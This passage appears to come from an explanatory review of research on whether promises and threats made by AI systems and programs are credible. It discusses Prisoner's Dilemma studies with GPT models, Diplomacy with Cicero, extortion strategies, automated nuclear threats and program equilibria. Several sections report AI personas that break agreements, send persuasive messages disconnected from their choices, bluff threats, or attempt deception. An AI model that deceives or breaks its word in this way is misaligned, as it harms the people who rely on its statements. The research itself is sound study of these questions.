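Participants may also have thought harder about whether to believe the AI than whether to believe a person. When they could chat before every round, they brought up credibility or reliability in 12% of their conversations with the AI and 2% of those with another participant. Some of this difference may just reflect longer conversations, because participants had three times as long to write to the AI, to allow for delays in its replies.

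A follow-up experiment could measure participants' estimates of *p* before and after they talk to the AI. It could also compare a promise with a message that explains the payoffs but commits the AI to nothing. If participants cooperated equally after both messages, belief in the promise would explain little of their cooperation.

### An AI that keeps every promise

People can fully believe a machine's promise and still take advantage of it. For *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,152 students at five Chinese universities to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Participants had a new partner each round, and each player sent two messages before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. Each player received 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player got 10 points and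 the defector got 80.

The change of partners makes this a harder test than the game with GPT-5.2. Participants have no future cooperation with the same partner to protect, so no value of *p* makes cooperating profitable. Defecting gains a participant 10 points if the partner is certain to cooperate and 30 if the partner is certain to defect. Believing a promise therefore reduces the points participants expect to give up by cooperating, but they still need a reason to give up the rest, such as a sense of fairness.

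The AI partners were copies of GPT-4, each given one of three personas. The cooperative persona was told to seek the best result for both players, the selfish persona to care only about its own points, and the fair persona to put itself first while also valuing fairness and the other player's interests. All three received the same guidance on how to reason and write messages, and none was told to keep or break agreements.

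Participants who knew that their partners were machines cooperated with the fair persona about as often as other participants did with people. Compared with cooperation between people, they cooperated 0.52 standard deviations less with the cooperative persona and 0.97 less with the selfish one. When the researchers said only that partners might be machines or humans, these gaps shrank to 0.19 and 0.46, and participants still cooperated with the fair persona about as often as others did with people.

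The cooperative persona kept its promises consistently, and participants rated it more trustworthy than people rated their human partners. Yet participants who agreed to cooperate with it broke their agreement more often than those who made the same agreement with the fair persona. People believed its promises, but the promises were not very effective at getting them to keep their own. Someone who expects a partner to cooperate no matter what can see this as a reason to cooperate too, or as a chance to exploit the partner safely.

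Wang and colleagues paid a bonus to participants who correctly estimated how often others in their group had cooperated. Participants who played with the fair persona gave the highest estimates, above even those who played with people. Estimates for the cooperative persona were split because some participants expected others to reciprocate and some expected them to take advantage. These estimates predicted participants' own cooperation better than any other answer they gave. Trustworthiness ratings also predicted cooperation between people, but with AI partners, ratings of intelligence and fairness were better predictors.

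The fair persona sometimes broke its promises. Across all three personas, participants cooperated most with AIs that broke a small share of their promises. In the curve that Wang and colleagues fitted to the data, cooperation peaks when an AI breaks a little under one in five. They suggest that the fair persona resembled a typical human cooperator, who is willing to cooperate but stops when others don't.

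That does not mean that breaking promises made people cooperate, because the researchers varied the whole persona, not the number of broken promises. The fair persona also persuaded more people to agree to cooperate. The experiment does show that perfect reliability isn't enough to secure cooperation when the other side has nothing to lose by defecting. GPT-5.2 was reliable too, but it told participants that it would respond to a defection, and it had later rounds in which to do so.

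### When a person sends an AI's promise

An AI can also write a promise that someone else has to keep. To study this, Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in times of AI*, ran an online trust game with 1,082 people. The first player could end the game with £1.25 for each side or leave the outcome to the second player. The second player could then either keep £3.50 and leave the first with nothing, or take £2.50 and roll a die that gave the first player a five in six chance of £3. A first player who got nothing could not tell a broken promise from bad luck.

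If the second player rolls, the first receives £2.50 on average, twice the safe amount. A first player who cares only about average winnings should therefore trust the second player if the chance of a roll is above one half.

In one version of the game, second players could write a message beforehand. In another, they could write one or choose from five promises that ChatGPT had written, such as "Trust me, choose IN and I'll ROLL." First players knew that these promises were available. In a third version, which allowed no messages, 42% of first players trusted their partner.

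| | Own messages only | ChatGPT promises also available |
|---|---|---|
| Second players who made a promise | 56% | 82% |
| First players' estimate of how many would roll, after seeing a promise | 63% | 57% |
| First players who trusted after seeing a promise | 62% | 57% |
| Second players who rolled after making a promise | 79% | 78% |
| First players who trusted, with or without a promise | 56% | 51% |

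With ChatGPT's help, second players made many more promises, but first players' belief in each one fell from 63% to 57%. This drop is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers could not detect a difference in overall trust between the two versions. The lower belief was still a mistake, because people who used ChatGPT's words kept their promises as often as people who wrote their own. Bogliacino and colleagues had expected less trustworthy players to prefer the ready-made promises, perhaps to feel less guilty about breaking them, but found no sign of this.

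First players could not easily identify which promises came from ChatGPT. The researchers had chosen messages that no more than half of an earlier group recognised as AI-written, and they told participants so. First players' greater doubt therefore probably did not come from the style of a particular message. They may have reasoned that a well-worded promise reveals little about the sender when anybody can make one with a click.

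The behaviour of the second players gives this reasoning some support. When they had to write their own messages, 79% of those who made a promise rolled, compared with 49% of those who did not. With ready-made promises available, the figures were 78% and 64%, although only 33 people in that version made no promise. Promises were then less useful for telling reliable partners from unreliable ones, mostly because more of those who made none also rolled. First players nevertheless became very suspicious of silence, and only 9 of the 32 who received no message trusted their partner.

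Judging an AI's own promise is different from judging a promise it worded for a person. In the trust game, a person decided whether to roll and ChatGPT supplied only the wording, so the recipient had to judge whether someone who picks a ready-made promise means it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 both wrote the promise and chose the move, so the participant had to judge whether its moves would match its messages.

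If an employee at the camera shop uses an AI to write "I'll make sure you get the $15 back", the buyer is relying on the employee, and the polished wording should add little to the buyer's trust. If the AI itself will issue the refund, the sentence doesn't reflect anyone's effort or sincerity. GPT-5.2 promised to cooperate in nearly every conversation, so its promise could not have helped anyone tell good copies of the model from bad ones. The buyer would learn more from the AI's record with other customers, since copies of the same model with the same instructions tend to behave alike.

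### How often language models keep their word

GPT-5.2 usually did what it said it would in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When participants could chat before every round, Anwar and Georgalos could check 655 of the AI's statements of a rule against its next move, and the move followed the rule in 92% of cases. Statements that it would cooperate if the participant did were even more reliable, with cooperation following in 94% of cases after a single conversation before play and in 98% with chat before every round. These last two figures also include participants' statements, but the AI made about 95% of the statements in the single conversations and an even larger share when there was chat before every round. The figures are therefore much better evidence about GPT-5.2 than about people, although Anwar and Georgalos present them as evidence that people keep their promises to an AI.

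The same is true of the threats, which were carried out less often than the promises were kept. When one player had defected in the previous round and the other threatened punishment, the player who made the threat then defected only half the time. Nearly all of these threats came from the AI too. Some of the threats that weren't followed by defection may not have been bluffs, because a message that offers a fresh start and warns against another defection also contains a threat, and cooperating after sending it is consistent with the message.

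GPT-5.2's good record comes from a game where keeping its word was also profitable. A player could expect 150 points from lasting cooperation but only 105 from defecting against a partner who would retaliate, so even a purely selfish player had reason to do what the AI promised. The camera shop has no such reason to pay its refund unless the buyer can damage its reputation or take it to court.

The persona experiment is a better guide to such cases, since breaking a promise always earned more points in that round. The three personas used the same model, and their instructions differed only in a short description of the kind of player each was supposed to be. All three regularly reached agreements to cooperate. The cooperative persona kept them, the fair one sometimes broke them, and the selfish one often broke them.

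Participants could not have seen this difference in the writing. They judged the selfish persona's messages about as good as human partners' messages, though slightly less concise and coherent. This is less surprising given the AI's instructions. Before it sent its first message, it was told to work out the best pair of choices and persuade the other player to go along. It made its own choice later, in a separate step. S#, by contrast, drew its messages from the strategy it was already following. A language model's promise may be a forecast of its own behaviour or just an attempt to influence someone else's, and the words can be the same in both cases.

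Models also differ in how often they keep promises. Wang and colleagues simulated games between AI systems and gave four models the same fair persona. GPT-4 broke the fewest promises and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke the most. All four models are now old, so these rankings are weak evidence about current systems, but they are a reason not to assume that one model will keep its promises as often as another.

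An AI can win a negotiation game without being good at persuasion. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) studied Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and may betray their allies. They ran about two dozen games between people and Cicero, an AI system that Meta built to play Diplomacy. Cicero consistently outplayed the people, but it had difficulty with deception and persuasion and relied on tactics instead. Its victories were therefore the wrong evidence for judging the value of its promises.

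A buyer similarly struggles to judge whether the AI seller will pay the refund. The AI's fluency doesn't help much, and neither does its record in dealings where honesty cost the shop nothing. The most useful evidence would be the shop's instructions to the AI and how often the AI has paid refunds to customers who were unlikely to come back, but a customer in a chat window usually can't see either.

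## When people give way to an AI's threats

A threat is often harder to believe than a promise because the target knows that carrying out a threat usually hurts both sides. Most of the evidence comes from bargaining between people. When researchers have had people bargain with a machine, it has usually been a simple program rather than a language model.

### Why people back down

Ellingsen and Johannesson's *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004) tested promises and threats in the same game with business and economics students in Stockholm. The game paired an investor with a partner the investor never met. The investor could spend 60 Swedish kronor to create 100, and the partner then proposed how to split the 100. If the investor refused the split, both got nothing and the investor lost the 60. To split the 40 kronor profit equally, the partner had to offer the investor 80.

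| | No messages | Investor could write | Partner could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Investors who invested | 35% | 64% | 53% |
| Average offer to the investor | 49 | 63 | 70 |
| Investor's average profit | −13 | −6 | +9 |

Nine of the 21 investors who could write to their partners threatened to refuse any offer below an amount they named. Four of the partners offered at least that amount, and five offered less. Only one of the five investors who were offered less carried out the threat. Another, who had threatened to refuse anything under 80 kronor, accepted 30.

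The partners' promises were much more reliable. Ten partners promised 70 or 80 kronor, received the investment and paid what they had promised. Seven others made similar promises, but their investors kept the money. Their caution is understandable, because an investor promised 80 kronor would gain 20 if the partner was honest and could lose 60 otherwise. By the formula for relying on a promise, that investor needed to be 75% sure the partner would pay.

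Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the difference by assuming that people dislike both unequal outcomes and breaking their word. Suppose the partner offers 50 kronor. If the investor accepts, she loses 10 kronor and the partner gains 50, a gap of 60. If she refuses, she loses 60 and the partner gains nothing, also a gap of 60. Carrying out a threat to refuse would cost her 50 kronor without making the outcome more equal.

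In their model, an investor who minds falling behind by a krona as much as losing one, and who would pay 20 kronor to avoid breaking her word, would refuse offers below about 33 kronor if she had made no threat. After threatening, she would refuse offers below 40, so her discomfort about backing down raises the lowest offer she would accept by only about 7 kronor. A partner who is equally uncomfortable about breaking his word, and who mildly dislikes being ahead, can credibly promise 40 kronor more than he would otherwise have offered, up to an equal split. Cheating would widen a lead he already dislikes, so the extra money is worth less to him.

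Five challenged threats are little evidence for this conclusion. Recipients might also have been good at spotting which messages were empty, although Ellingsen and Johannesson doubt that anyone could do this from a short note. They add that the result depends on who holds the power. In their game, the stronger side made promises and the weaker side made threats, and they suggest testing the reverse, with a hostage who makes promises and a kidnapper who makes threats.

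It isn't clear how this reasoning applies to an AI, because a buyer may expect the camera shop's program not to care about an unequal outcome or about going back on its word. In that case, its threat to walk away is believable only to the extent that its incentives or instructions would lead it to follow through.

### Threats take practice

Threats can also fail because people don't yet understand what they are for. Palacio García and Cortés Aguilar (2010), in *Never Retreat, Never Surrender*, studied this with 144 students in Granada who played a version of the hawk–dove game, in which each side wants the other to yield but both do badly if neither does. The payoffs were in euros, with player A's first:

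| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 5, 5 | 4, 8 |
| A stands firm | 8, 4 | 2, 2 |

Player A chose in advance how to respond to each of B's possible moves. If B stands firm, A does better by yielding, so a B who expects this can stand firm and collect €8. Player A can try to prevent that by threatening to stand firm whatever B does. If B believes the threat, yielding brings €4 and standing firm brings €2. With probability *p* that A means it, B should yield when

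4 > 2*p* + 8(1 − *p*), or in other words *p* > 2/3.

Some A players could show B the rule they had chosen, which made the threat binding. Others could send any message, true or false, and a third group could not send messages. Everyone played once, then ten more times with a new partner each time.

In the first game, the binding threat gave A no significant advantage. A players who could use it earned €5.90 on average, compared with €5.50 in each of the other groups. By the last game they earned €6.60, compared with €4.30 for those who could send any message and €3.60 for those who could send none. Their use of the threat rose from 49.7% in the first five repetitions to 71% in the last five. B players also became more likely to yield to a binding message as the rounds went on.

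Non-binding messages had the opposite result. Only about 35% of the threats to stand firm came from players whose chosen rule would have carried them out, below the two thirds needed to justify yielding. B players learned this, and the share who yielded fell from 30% in the first five repetitions to 20% in the last five.

Promises were no more reliable than threats in this game. In the most popular message, player A offered to yield if B yielded and stand firm if B stood firm. Each side would have received €5 if both yielded, but A had chosen to keep the promise in only about 18% of cases. So the Stockholm finding that people keep promises and abandon threats is not a general rule. In Granada, an A player who broke the promise got €8 instead of €5, and B had not first put money at risk by relying on it, which may have made lying easier.

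Even people who can make a binding threat tend to make moderate demands. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) let the responder in an ultimatum game over €12 announce a minimum that she could not later lower. The proposer received €2 if there was no deal, so a responder who cared only about money should have demanded €10. Responders mostly asked for about half. In later rounds nearly every pair reached a deal, whereas refusals remained common in the ordinary ultimatum game.

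Chlaß and Miettinen consider several explanations and favour two: people treat well those who treat them well, and they want both sides to have a fair opportunity. A program that bargains to maximise a shop's profit might have neither motive and demand the full €10. We therefore can't learn from their experiment how people respond when a binding threat comes with a greedy demand, which is the case that matters most with such a program.

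### Learning that the other side won't move

A buyer who isn't sure about a threat can test it by refusing and seeing what happens. Suppose 20% of sellers never concede, and that each of the others holds out in any given round with probability one half. The buyer asks for a discount *n* times and the seller refuses each time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this seller is one of the stubborn ones is

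0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ).

The chance that the seller is inflexible is one third after one refusal, one half after two, and two thirds after three. The chance of a fourth refusal is then five sixths, because even a flexible seller would refuse half the time.

How much the buyer learns from a refusal depends on how often flexible sellers refuse too. If they refused 90% of the time in each round, three refusals would raise the chance that the seller is stubborn from 20% to only about 26%. If shops programmed their AIs to refuse several times before giving a discount, a buyer who knew this would learn little from the first few refusals.

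Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, model what happens when both sides reason this way. A few bargainers are obstinate, meaning they always demand the same share, accept anything at least that good, and refuse everything else. The rest can compromise, but they gain by imitating the obstinate ones. Once the two sides have made incompatible demands, each waits for the other to give in, even though a later agreement is worth less to both.

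Flexible bargainers give in gradually, so each refusal makes it more likely that the person refusing is obstinate. In equilibrium, both sides become certain at the same moment that the other is obstinate. A flexible bargainer who became certain first would give in immediately, and the opponent, expecting this, would have waited for it. The side that starts with the weaker reputation for obstinacy sometimes gives in at the very start. If it doesn't, the other side thinks it more likely to be obstinate, which lets its reputation catch up.

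For example, suppose both sides make equally large demands and are equally patient, but the seller has a 20% chance of being obstinate and the buyer has a 5% chance. In the model, the buyer gives in at once with probability 1 − 5/20, or 75%. This modest difference in reputation ends most negotiations immediately, even though the seller is probably flexible and would have compromised eventually.

In the model, asking for more weakens a bargainer's position. If the seller wants nearly everything, the buyer has little to lose by waiting, and the seller's reputation for stubbornness grows more slowly. The seller's position is stronger if the buyer is impatient. Software may have this advantage over a customer, since it can repeat the same refusal all day and the customer has less time.

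*'Take it or Leave it' Offers* extends this kind of model to threats to leave the negotiation, such as the camera seller's. A flexible bargainer can make the threat believable by imitating someone who really would leave. A bargainer who can set such a deadline gains bargaining power.

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. They used computer players programmed to make one demand and never lower it. Participants knew about these players but not whether they were facing one, so a human could pass as a machine by making the same demand.

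Many did that. Others opened with demands low enough to be compatible with the stubborn players' demands, in effect giving way before any argument began. But participants also made aggressive demands more often than the theory predicts, and took longer to settle. Some people evidently yield to a counterpart they think is a stubborn program, while others take the chance to act like one.

The experiment provides limited evidence about how people react to AI, because participants didn't know when they had met a machine and the programs could only hold out. A buyer facing a real AI seller would know from the start that it was software, and might think the chance that it will never lower its price is much higher than 20%. That estimate should be much lower if other customers have reported getting discounts from the same program.

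### Refusing a robot's final offer

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining*, Guerra, Lavie and Turrini (2025) recruited 2,041 people in the UK for a simulated dispute about a defective phone. About a third of them played the buyer against a program called the Robot, which played the seller. Their instructions said that the Robot always made rational choices, had no memory of earlier rounds and did not learn.

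The defect was worth 150 points to the buyer with probability two thirds, and 50 points otherwise. Only the Robot knew the actual value. It made one offer, and if the buyer refused, the case went to trial. The court would award the buyer the full value of the defect, but the trial would cost each side 30 points. The Robot offered 120 points when the defect was worth 150 and 20 points when it was worth 50.

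For one group of buyers, the Robot backed each low offer with a commitment to pay an additional 50 points to a research fund if the buyer refused and the case went to trial. A seller who was hiding a serious defect would have had to pay 150, so the commitment was a reason to believe that the defect was minor.

| | No commitment possible | Commitment possible |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who accepted the offer of 20 | 13.9% | 19.4%, with the commitment attached |
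| Buyers who accepted the offer of 120 | 92% | 86%, with no commitment attached |

The commitment worked, but four out of five buyers still refused the low offer of 20 points. Guerra and colleagues call this over-rejection, because their theory predicted that 68% would accept that offer with the commitment attached. But refusing was sensible, because a buyer who refused could not end up with less than the offer. A trial would bring the buyer 20 points if the Robot was telling the truth and 120 if it wasn't. This also explains why nearly everyone accepted an offer of 120, the most a trial could bring.

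Some buyers turned down 120 points when the Robot could have made a commitment but didn't. Guerra and colleagues suggest that these buyers took the missing commitment as a bad sign. If so, giving an AI a way to prove it is serious could make people more suspicious when the AI doesn't use it.

People were willing to call a rational machine's bluff when they lost nothing by refusing, but this doesn't show what they would do if they had a lot to lose. The Robot also didn't have to carry out a threat itself, because a refusal led automatically to a trial. The buyers therefore had to judge whether the Robot was honest about the phone, not whether it would harm itself to carry out a threat.

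### Extortion without words

A program can also put pressure on people through its moves alone. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent*, discovered a family of strategies that can do this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a player earns 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. An extortion strategy ensures that, in the long run,

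(extorter's average − 1) = χ × (opponent's average − 1).

The 1 is each side's payoff from mutual defection, so the extorter's surplus over that payoff is always χ times the opponent's. The opponent can change the size of both surpluses but not their ratio.

With χ = 3, one such strategy uses the following probabilities of cooperating, which depend only on what happened in the last round:

| Last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
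|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the opponent always cooperates, only the first two rows matter. Let *x* be the long-run share of rounds in which the extorter cooperates. Then *x* = (11/13)*x* + (7/26)(1 − *x*), so *x* = 7/11. The opponent earns 3 points in those rounds and nothing in the others, an average of about 1.91. The extorter earns 3 points in 7/11 of rounds and 5 in the rest, an average of about 3.73. Its surplus is 2.73, three times the opponent's 0.91.

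Someone who cares only about their own points should accept the extortion, because they earn 1.91 points a round if they fully cooperate and end up with 1 if they always defect. But refusing also punishes the extorter, who loses 2.73 points a round while the other player gives up only 0.91. The greedier the strategy, the more the extorter loses for each point the other player gives up.

In *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), participants played 60 rounds against a program but weren't told it was one. The program followed either an extortion strategy or a generous one, which lets the opponent do at least as well as itself. The extorting programs earned more than each of their human opponents but less than the generous programs. People withheld some cooperation from the extorters even though this cost them money,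 and it cost the extorters more.

Extortion did better in a later experiment, reported in *Extortion Can Outperform Generosity in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016). People played for several hundred rounds. When they knew their opponent was a computer, the extortion strategy earned more than the generous one. After they had time to learn, people cooperated with the extorting program about as often as with the generous one. More than half of the extorting programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

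The two experiments differed in both the length of the game and what people knew, so comparing the later one with the 2014 one can't show how much each difference contributed. But the two probably work together. Punishing a person might teach them to behave better, and it can be satisfying even if it doesn't. Both reasons are weaker with a program that will always follow the same rule, and a long game gives people time to discover that it will.

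Human extorters can also wear people down by holding firm. In *Extortion Strategies Resist Disciplining When Higher Competitiveness Is Rewarded with Extra Gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) gave a bonus to whichever of two human players finished ahead. Some players then used extortion and would not stop when their partners tried to discipline them. The partners eventually gave in, but their resistance had reduced the extorters' earnings so much that extortion was profitable only because of the bonus.

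These results suggest that people pay to punish when they think the other side may change its behaviour, and yield once they are convinced it won't. A language model doesn't fit clearly into either case. An argument can change its position, which gives a customer a reason to resist. But if each customer talks to a new copy, punishing one copy may not help the next customer unless the shop notices the lost sales and changes the model's instructions.

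An extortion strategy also differs from a stated threat in that people have to work out the pattern from dozens of moves, and some may never realise that they would earn more by cooperating. A language model could tell them this. They might then learn faster, but the unfairness would also be obvious, and they might resist sooner. The extortion experiments had no messages, so they don't show which effect would be stronger.

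### Threats between people and GPT-5.2

None of these experiments compared people who received an explicit threat from a language model with people who didn't. The closest evidence comes from Anwar and Georgalos, who had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-5.2. The model combined its threats with promises, so the effect of the threats alone is unknown.

In the group that could not chat, GPT-5.2 punished without warning. It almost always answered a defection with defection, for 2.4 rounds on average, and in roughly 60% of cases it continued until the game ended. Even so, Anwar and Georgalos estimate that about 40% of these participants followed a strategy of always defecting, compared with 2% of participants who had one conversation before play. Most people seem to need more than the punishment itself to stop defecting, at least in games that last five rounds on average. But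 a threat may have been only a small part of what the conversation added.

Participants rarely threatened the AI in return. They made threats in 10.9% of their messages before play, and in 1.6% of their messages when they could chat before every round. Participants who chatted with another person before every round made no threats in 932 messages. If anything, people were slightly more willing to threaten the AI than another person, perhaps because the AI had usually threatened them and they copied its way of talking.

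These numbers also undercut Anwar and Georgalos's conclusion that participants carry out only about half of their threats. In the group that figure comes from, participants made only about 14 threats, so at least 94 of the 108 must have come from GPT-5.2.

The exact rate at which players carried out threats is also uncertain. Anwar and Georgalos used a program to classify the messages and checked a sample by hand. In that sample, players carried out 47% of 19 threats according to the program's coding, and 61% of 23 according to the hand coding.

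With chat before every round, people also left about two thirds of the AI's defections unpunished. This may have been partly because they felt they deserved it, since the participant had defected first in 95% of the games where cooperation broke down.

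## How automation, inspection and liability bind an AI to its word

When GPT-5.2 threatened to punish a defection, nothing stopped it from cooperating in the next round anyway, and it often did. The camera buyer has a similar worry about the refund, since the shop's AI makes the promise today and the money isn't due for a month. The shop could reassure the buyer with a commitment device. It could have a program send the $15 without anyone's approval, let the buyer read that program, or operate under a law that makes it liable for what its AI says. Each gives the buyer a reason to believe the promise, but each still requires some trust.

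### Automatic threats

Automation removes the chance to back out of a threat. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Nuclear threats against a nuclear-armed country are hard to believe because carrying them out would invite destruction in return. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that a leader could make such a threat more believable by handing the launch decision to a computer, which won't take retaliation into account unless somebody programs it to.

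The Soviet Union built something close to this during the Cold War. Once activated, a system called Dead Hand monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, then checked whether it still had a link to the country's leaders. If the link was gone, it gave a lower-level official in a bunker the authority to launch. A person still made the final decision, and the system was meant to retaliate for an attack that had already happened. Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to know whether full automation would also help a country that was itself the aggressor.

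Researchers asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version of the scenario, he keeps control of the launch. In the other, Russia's AI systems will launch the attack automatically if its early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft.

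Respondents estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, which measures the threat's credibility, and how likely it was to use one by mistake even if NATO held back. They also said how far they would support British strikes alongside NATO, which measures the threat's effectiveness. The table shows how answers differed between the automated threat and the ordinary one.

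| | First public sample | Second public sample | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | 12.3 points higher | higher | about 39% for both threats |
| Attitude to British strikes | 20% strongly opposed, up from 10.9% | no significant difference | support about 9 points lower |
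| Perceived chance of accidental use | over 13 points higher | higher | no significant difference |

In the first study, Schwartz and Horowitz told participants who read the automated threat that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision, and told those who read the ordinary threat that Putin would. They dropped both statements from the later studies because a real system might have an override. People in the second sample still found the automated threat more credible, but they were not clearly more willing to back down.

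Even in the first sample, 42% to 47% of people still supported British strikes, depending on the version they read. Support differed by at most five points while strong opposition rose by nine, so some of that rise must have come from people who would otherwise have been neutral or mildly opposed. Automation seems to have strengthened some people's existing caution more than it changed minds.

### Why the simple model predicts less

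Giving way to a threat leads to a better outcome on average when (*p* − *q*)*H* is greater than the loss from complying. Here *p* is the chance of a nuclear strike if NATO attacks, *q* is the chance if NATO holds back, and *H* is the harm a strike would do. In the first sample, automation raised *p* by 12.3 points and *q* by slightly more. Because *p* − *q* barely changed, a person who weighed only average outcomes should have been no more willing to back down.

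Perhaps respondents left accidents out when they estimated *p*. The full chance of a strike after NATO attacks would then be *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*, because an accident could still happen if Russia did not respond to the attack. Subtracting *q* leaves *p*(1 − *q*) as the extra risk from attacking. If automation raised *p* from 40% to 52% and *q* from 30% to 43%, the extra risk would go from 28% to just under 30%, which is still a weak reason to change one's mind. But these figures are averages, and some respondents may have raised their estimate of *p* without raising *q*.

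Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might itself encourage people to back down. In the formula, an accident gives no reason to back down if it is equally likely whether or not they do, but respondents may not have compared the two risks. They may also have expected Russia to switch the system off once the crisis was over, so backing down would shorten the time during which an accident could happen.

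The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because they found the automated threat no more credible but were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, since the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer as they might with Putin. Some may have preferred not to gamble on an uncertain estimate when the result could be nuclear war. MPs might also have thought they could justify a retreat to voters more easily by pointing to an unprecedented machine.

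In the first explanation, two people with the same *p* act differently because one is less confident in it. In the second, complying has a smaller downside, and *p* doesn't matter. Schwartz and Horowitz tested neither explanation. Each MP judged both versions, in random order, so some may have felt they ought to give different answers. But that would have affected the credibility question too, where the averages were almost the same. With only 117 MPs, the study could also have been too small to detect a modest difference in credibility.

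### Proving that the machine is on

Schwartz and Horowitz told everyone who read about the automated system that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed it was switched on. This let them measure the effect of automation once people believe it is active, but a real opponent would first have to be convinced. If the probability that the system is really active is *r*, and people treat an inactive system like an ordinary threat, the first study's gain in credibility shrinks from 12.3 points to 12.3*r*, which is about six points at *r* = 0.5 and three at *r* = 0.25.

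In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), the same researchers explain why *r* might be low. Leaders dislike giving up control over such decisions, and a country that could benefit from an automated threat has an incentive to pretend it has built one. It is also unlikely to publish the system's source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. A demonstration, a public statement that puts the leader's reputation at stake or a record of truthful claims could make the threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz think that even a modest chance that the system exists could make opponents consider backing down. The MPs' answers offer some support for this, but the experiments did not vary how sure participants were that the system existed.

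The experiments also study a person who uses a machine to commit himself, whereas the camera shop's AI both makes the threat and conducts the negotiation. A language model instructed to walk away is a weak commitment device because an unusual request or a good argument may still change its reply. The shop could strengthen the threat with a simple rule outside the model that closes the chat as soon as a customer asks for a discount. The buyer would then need to believe that this rule exists and that the shop won't reopen the chat the next day.

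### Reading the other side's program

A buyer who can inspect the shop's rule has less to guess. Game theorists have studied an extreme case in which each player submits a program to play for them, and every program can read the others' code before it acts. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea from Schelling's work on conditional threats to a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz, who used the term "program equilibrium" for a set of programs in which no player could do better by submitting a different one.

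In Susan and Roberto's joint project, each earned 7 points if both worked hard and 6 if both slacked, while a lone slacker got 8. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) quotes a very short program that solves their problem by comparing the other player's code with its own, then cooperating if they match and defecting if they don't. If both submit it, both work hard and get 7. If Susan submits anything else, Roberto's program slacks and she gets at most 6. Roberto can rely on Susan's commitment when his program can read it as code, though he had no reason to believe her when she only said "I'll work hard if you do."

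Readable code doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that any equilibrium of the original game remains one if each player submits a program that ignores the other's and always makes its equilibrium move. If Roberto's program always slacks, Susan can do no better than to slack too. The players still need to settle on the cooperative pair of programs, and each may guess wrong about what the other will submit.

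The matching program is also fragile, because an extra space in Roberto's code would make Susan's program treat him as a defector. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a sturdier approach in which a program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. When both programs do this, Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, allows the proofs to succeed despite their apparent circularity, even if the programs use different code.

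Another approach is to run the other program and see what it does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, they can start a chain of simulations that continues until one eventually cooperates outright. The programs before it copy that answer, so both players cooperate. With ε at 5%, the chain lasts about 20 steps on average. If Susan instead submitted a program that always slacks, she would get 8 points 5% of the time and 6 otherwise, an average of 6.1, less than the 7 she could have had.

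The camera buyer has no program to submit, and the shop can't read the buyer's mind. But the buyer pays first, so only the shop's side has to be readable. A smart contract could make it so. This is a program, usually on a blockchain, that pays out automatically when certain conditions are met. It might keep $15 of the buyer's $210 and send it back after 30 days. The shop would have no later decision to make, and anyone who understood the code could check that in advance.

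The buyer would still have to trust that the shop runs the published code and cannot replace it. Most customers can't read code, so they would rely on whoever checked it for them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* points out that cryptographic commitment mechanisms also bring security risks. A refund that depends only on the date is fairly easy to automate. If the refund depends on whether the camera came back undamaged, someone has to report that to the program, and both sides have to trust the report.

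### Why a language model is harder to inspect

A large language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, the shop's instructions and the conversation so far. No single line in the model makes it pay the refund after 30 days. Even if the shop published the weights, an ordinary customer could not use them to predict what the model would do. The shop could also change the instructions or replace the model after the sale.

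Simulation is a partial substitute that works even on programs that are hard to interpret. A consumer group could run many trial purchases with the same model and instructions. If 100 out of 100 trials ended in a refund, the true failure rate would probably be below about 3%, since a model that failed 3% of the time would pass all 100 less than 5% of the time. This holds only if the trials resemble real sales, the model treats testers like other customers, and the shop changes nothing afterwards. A buyer in a chat window can't run such a test, so the group would have to publish its results.

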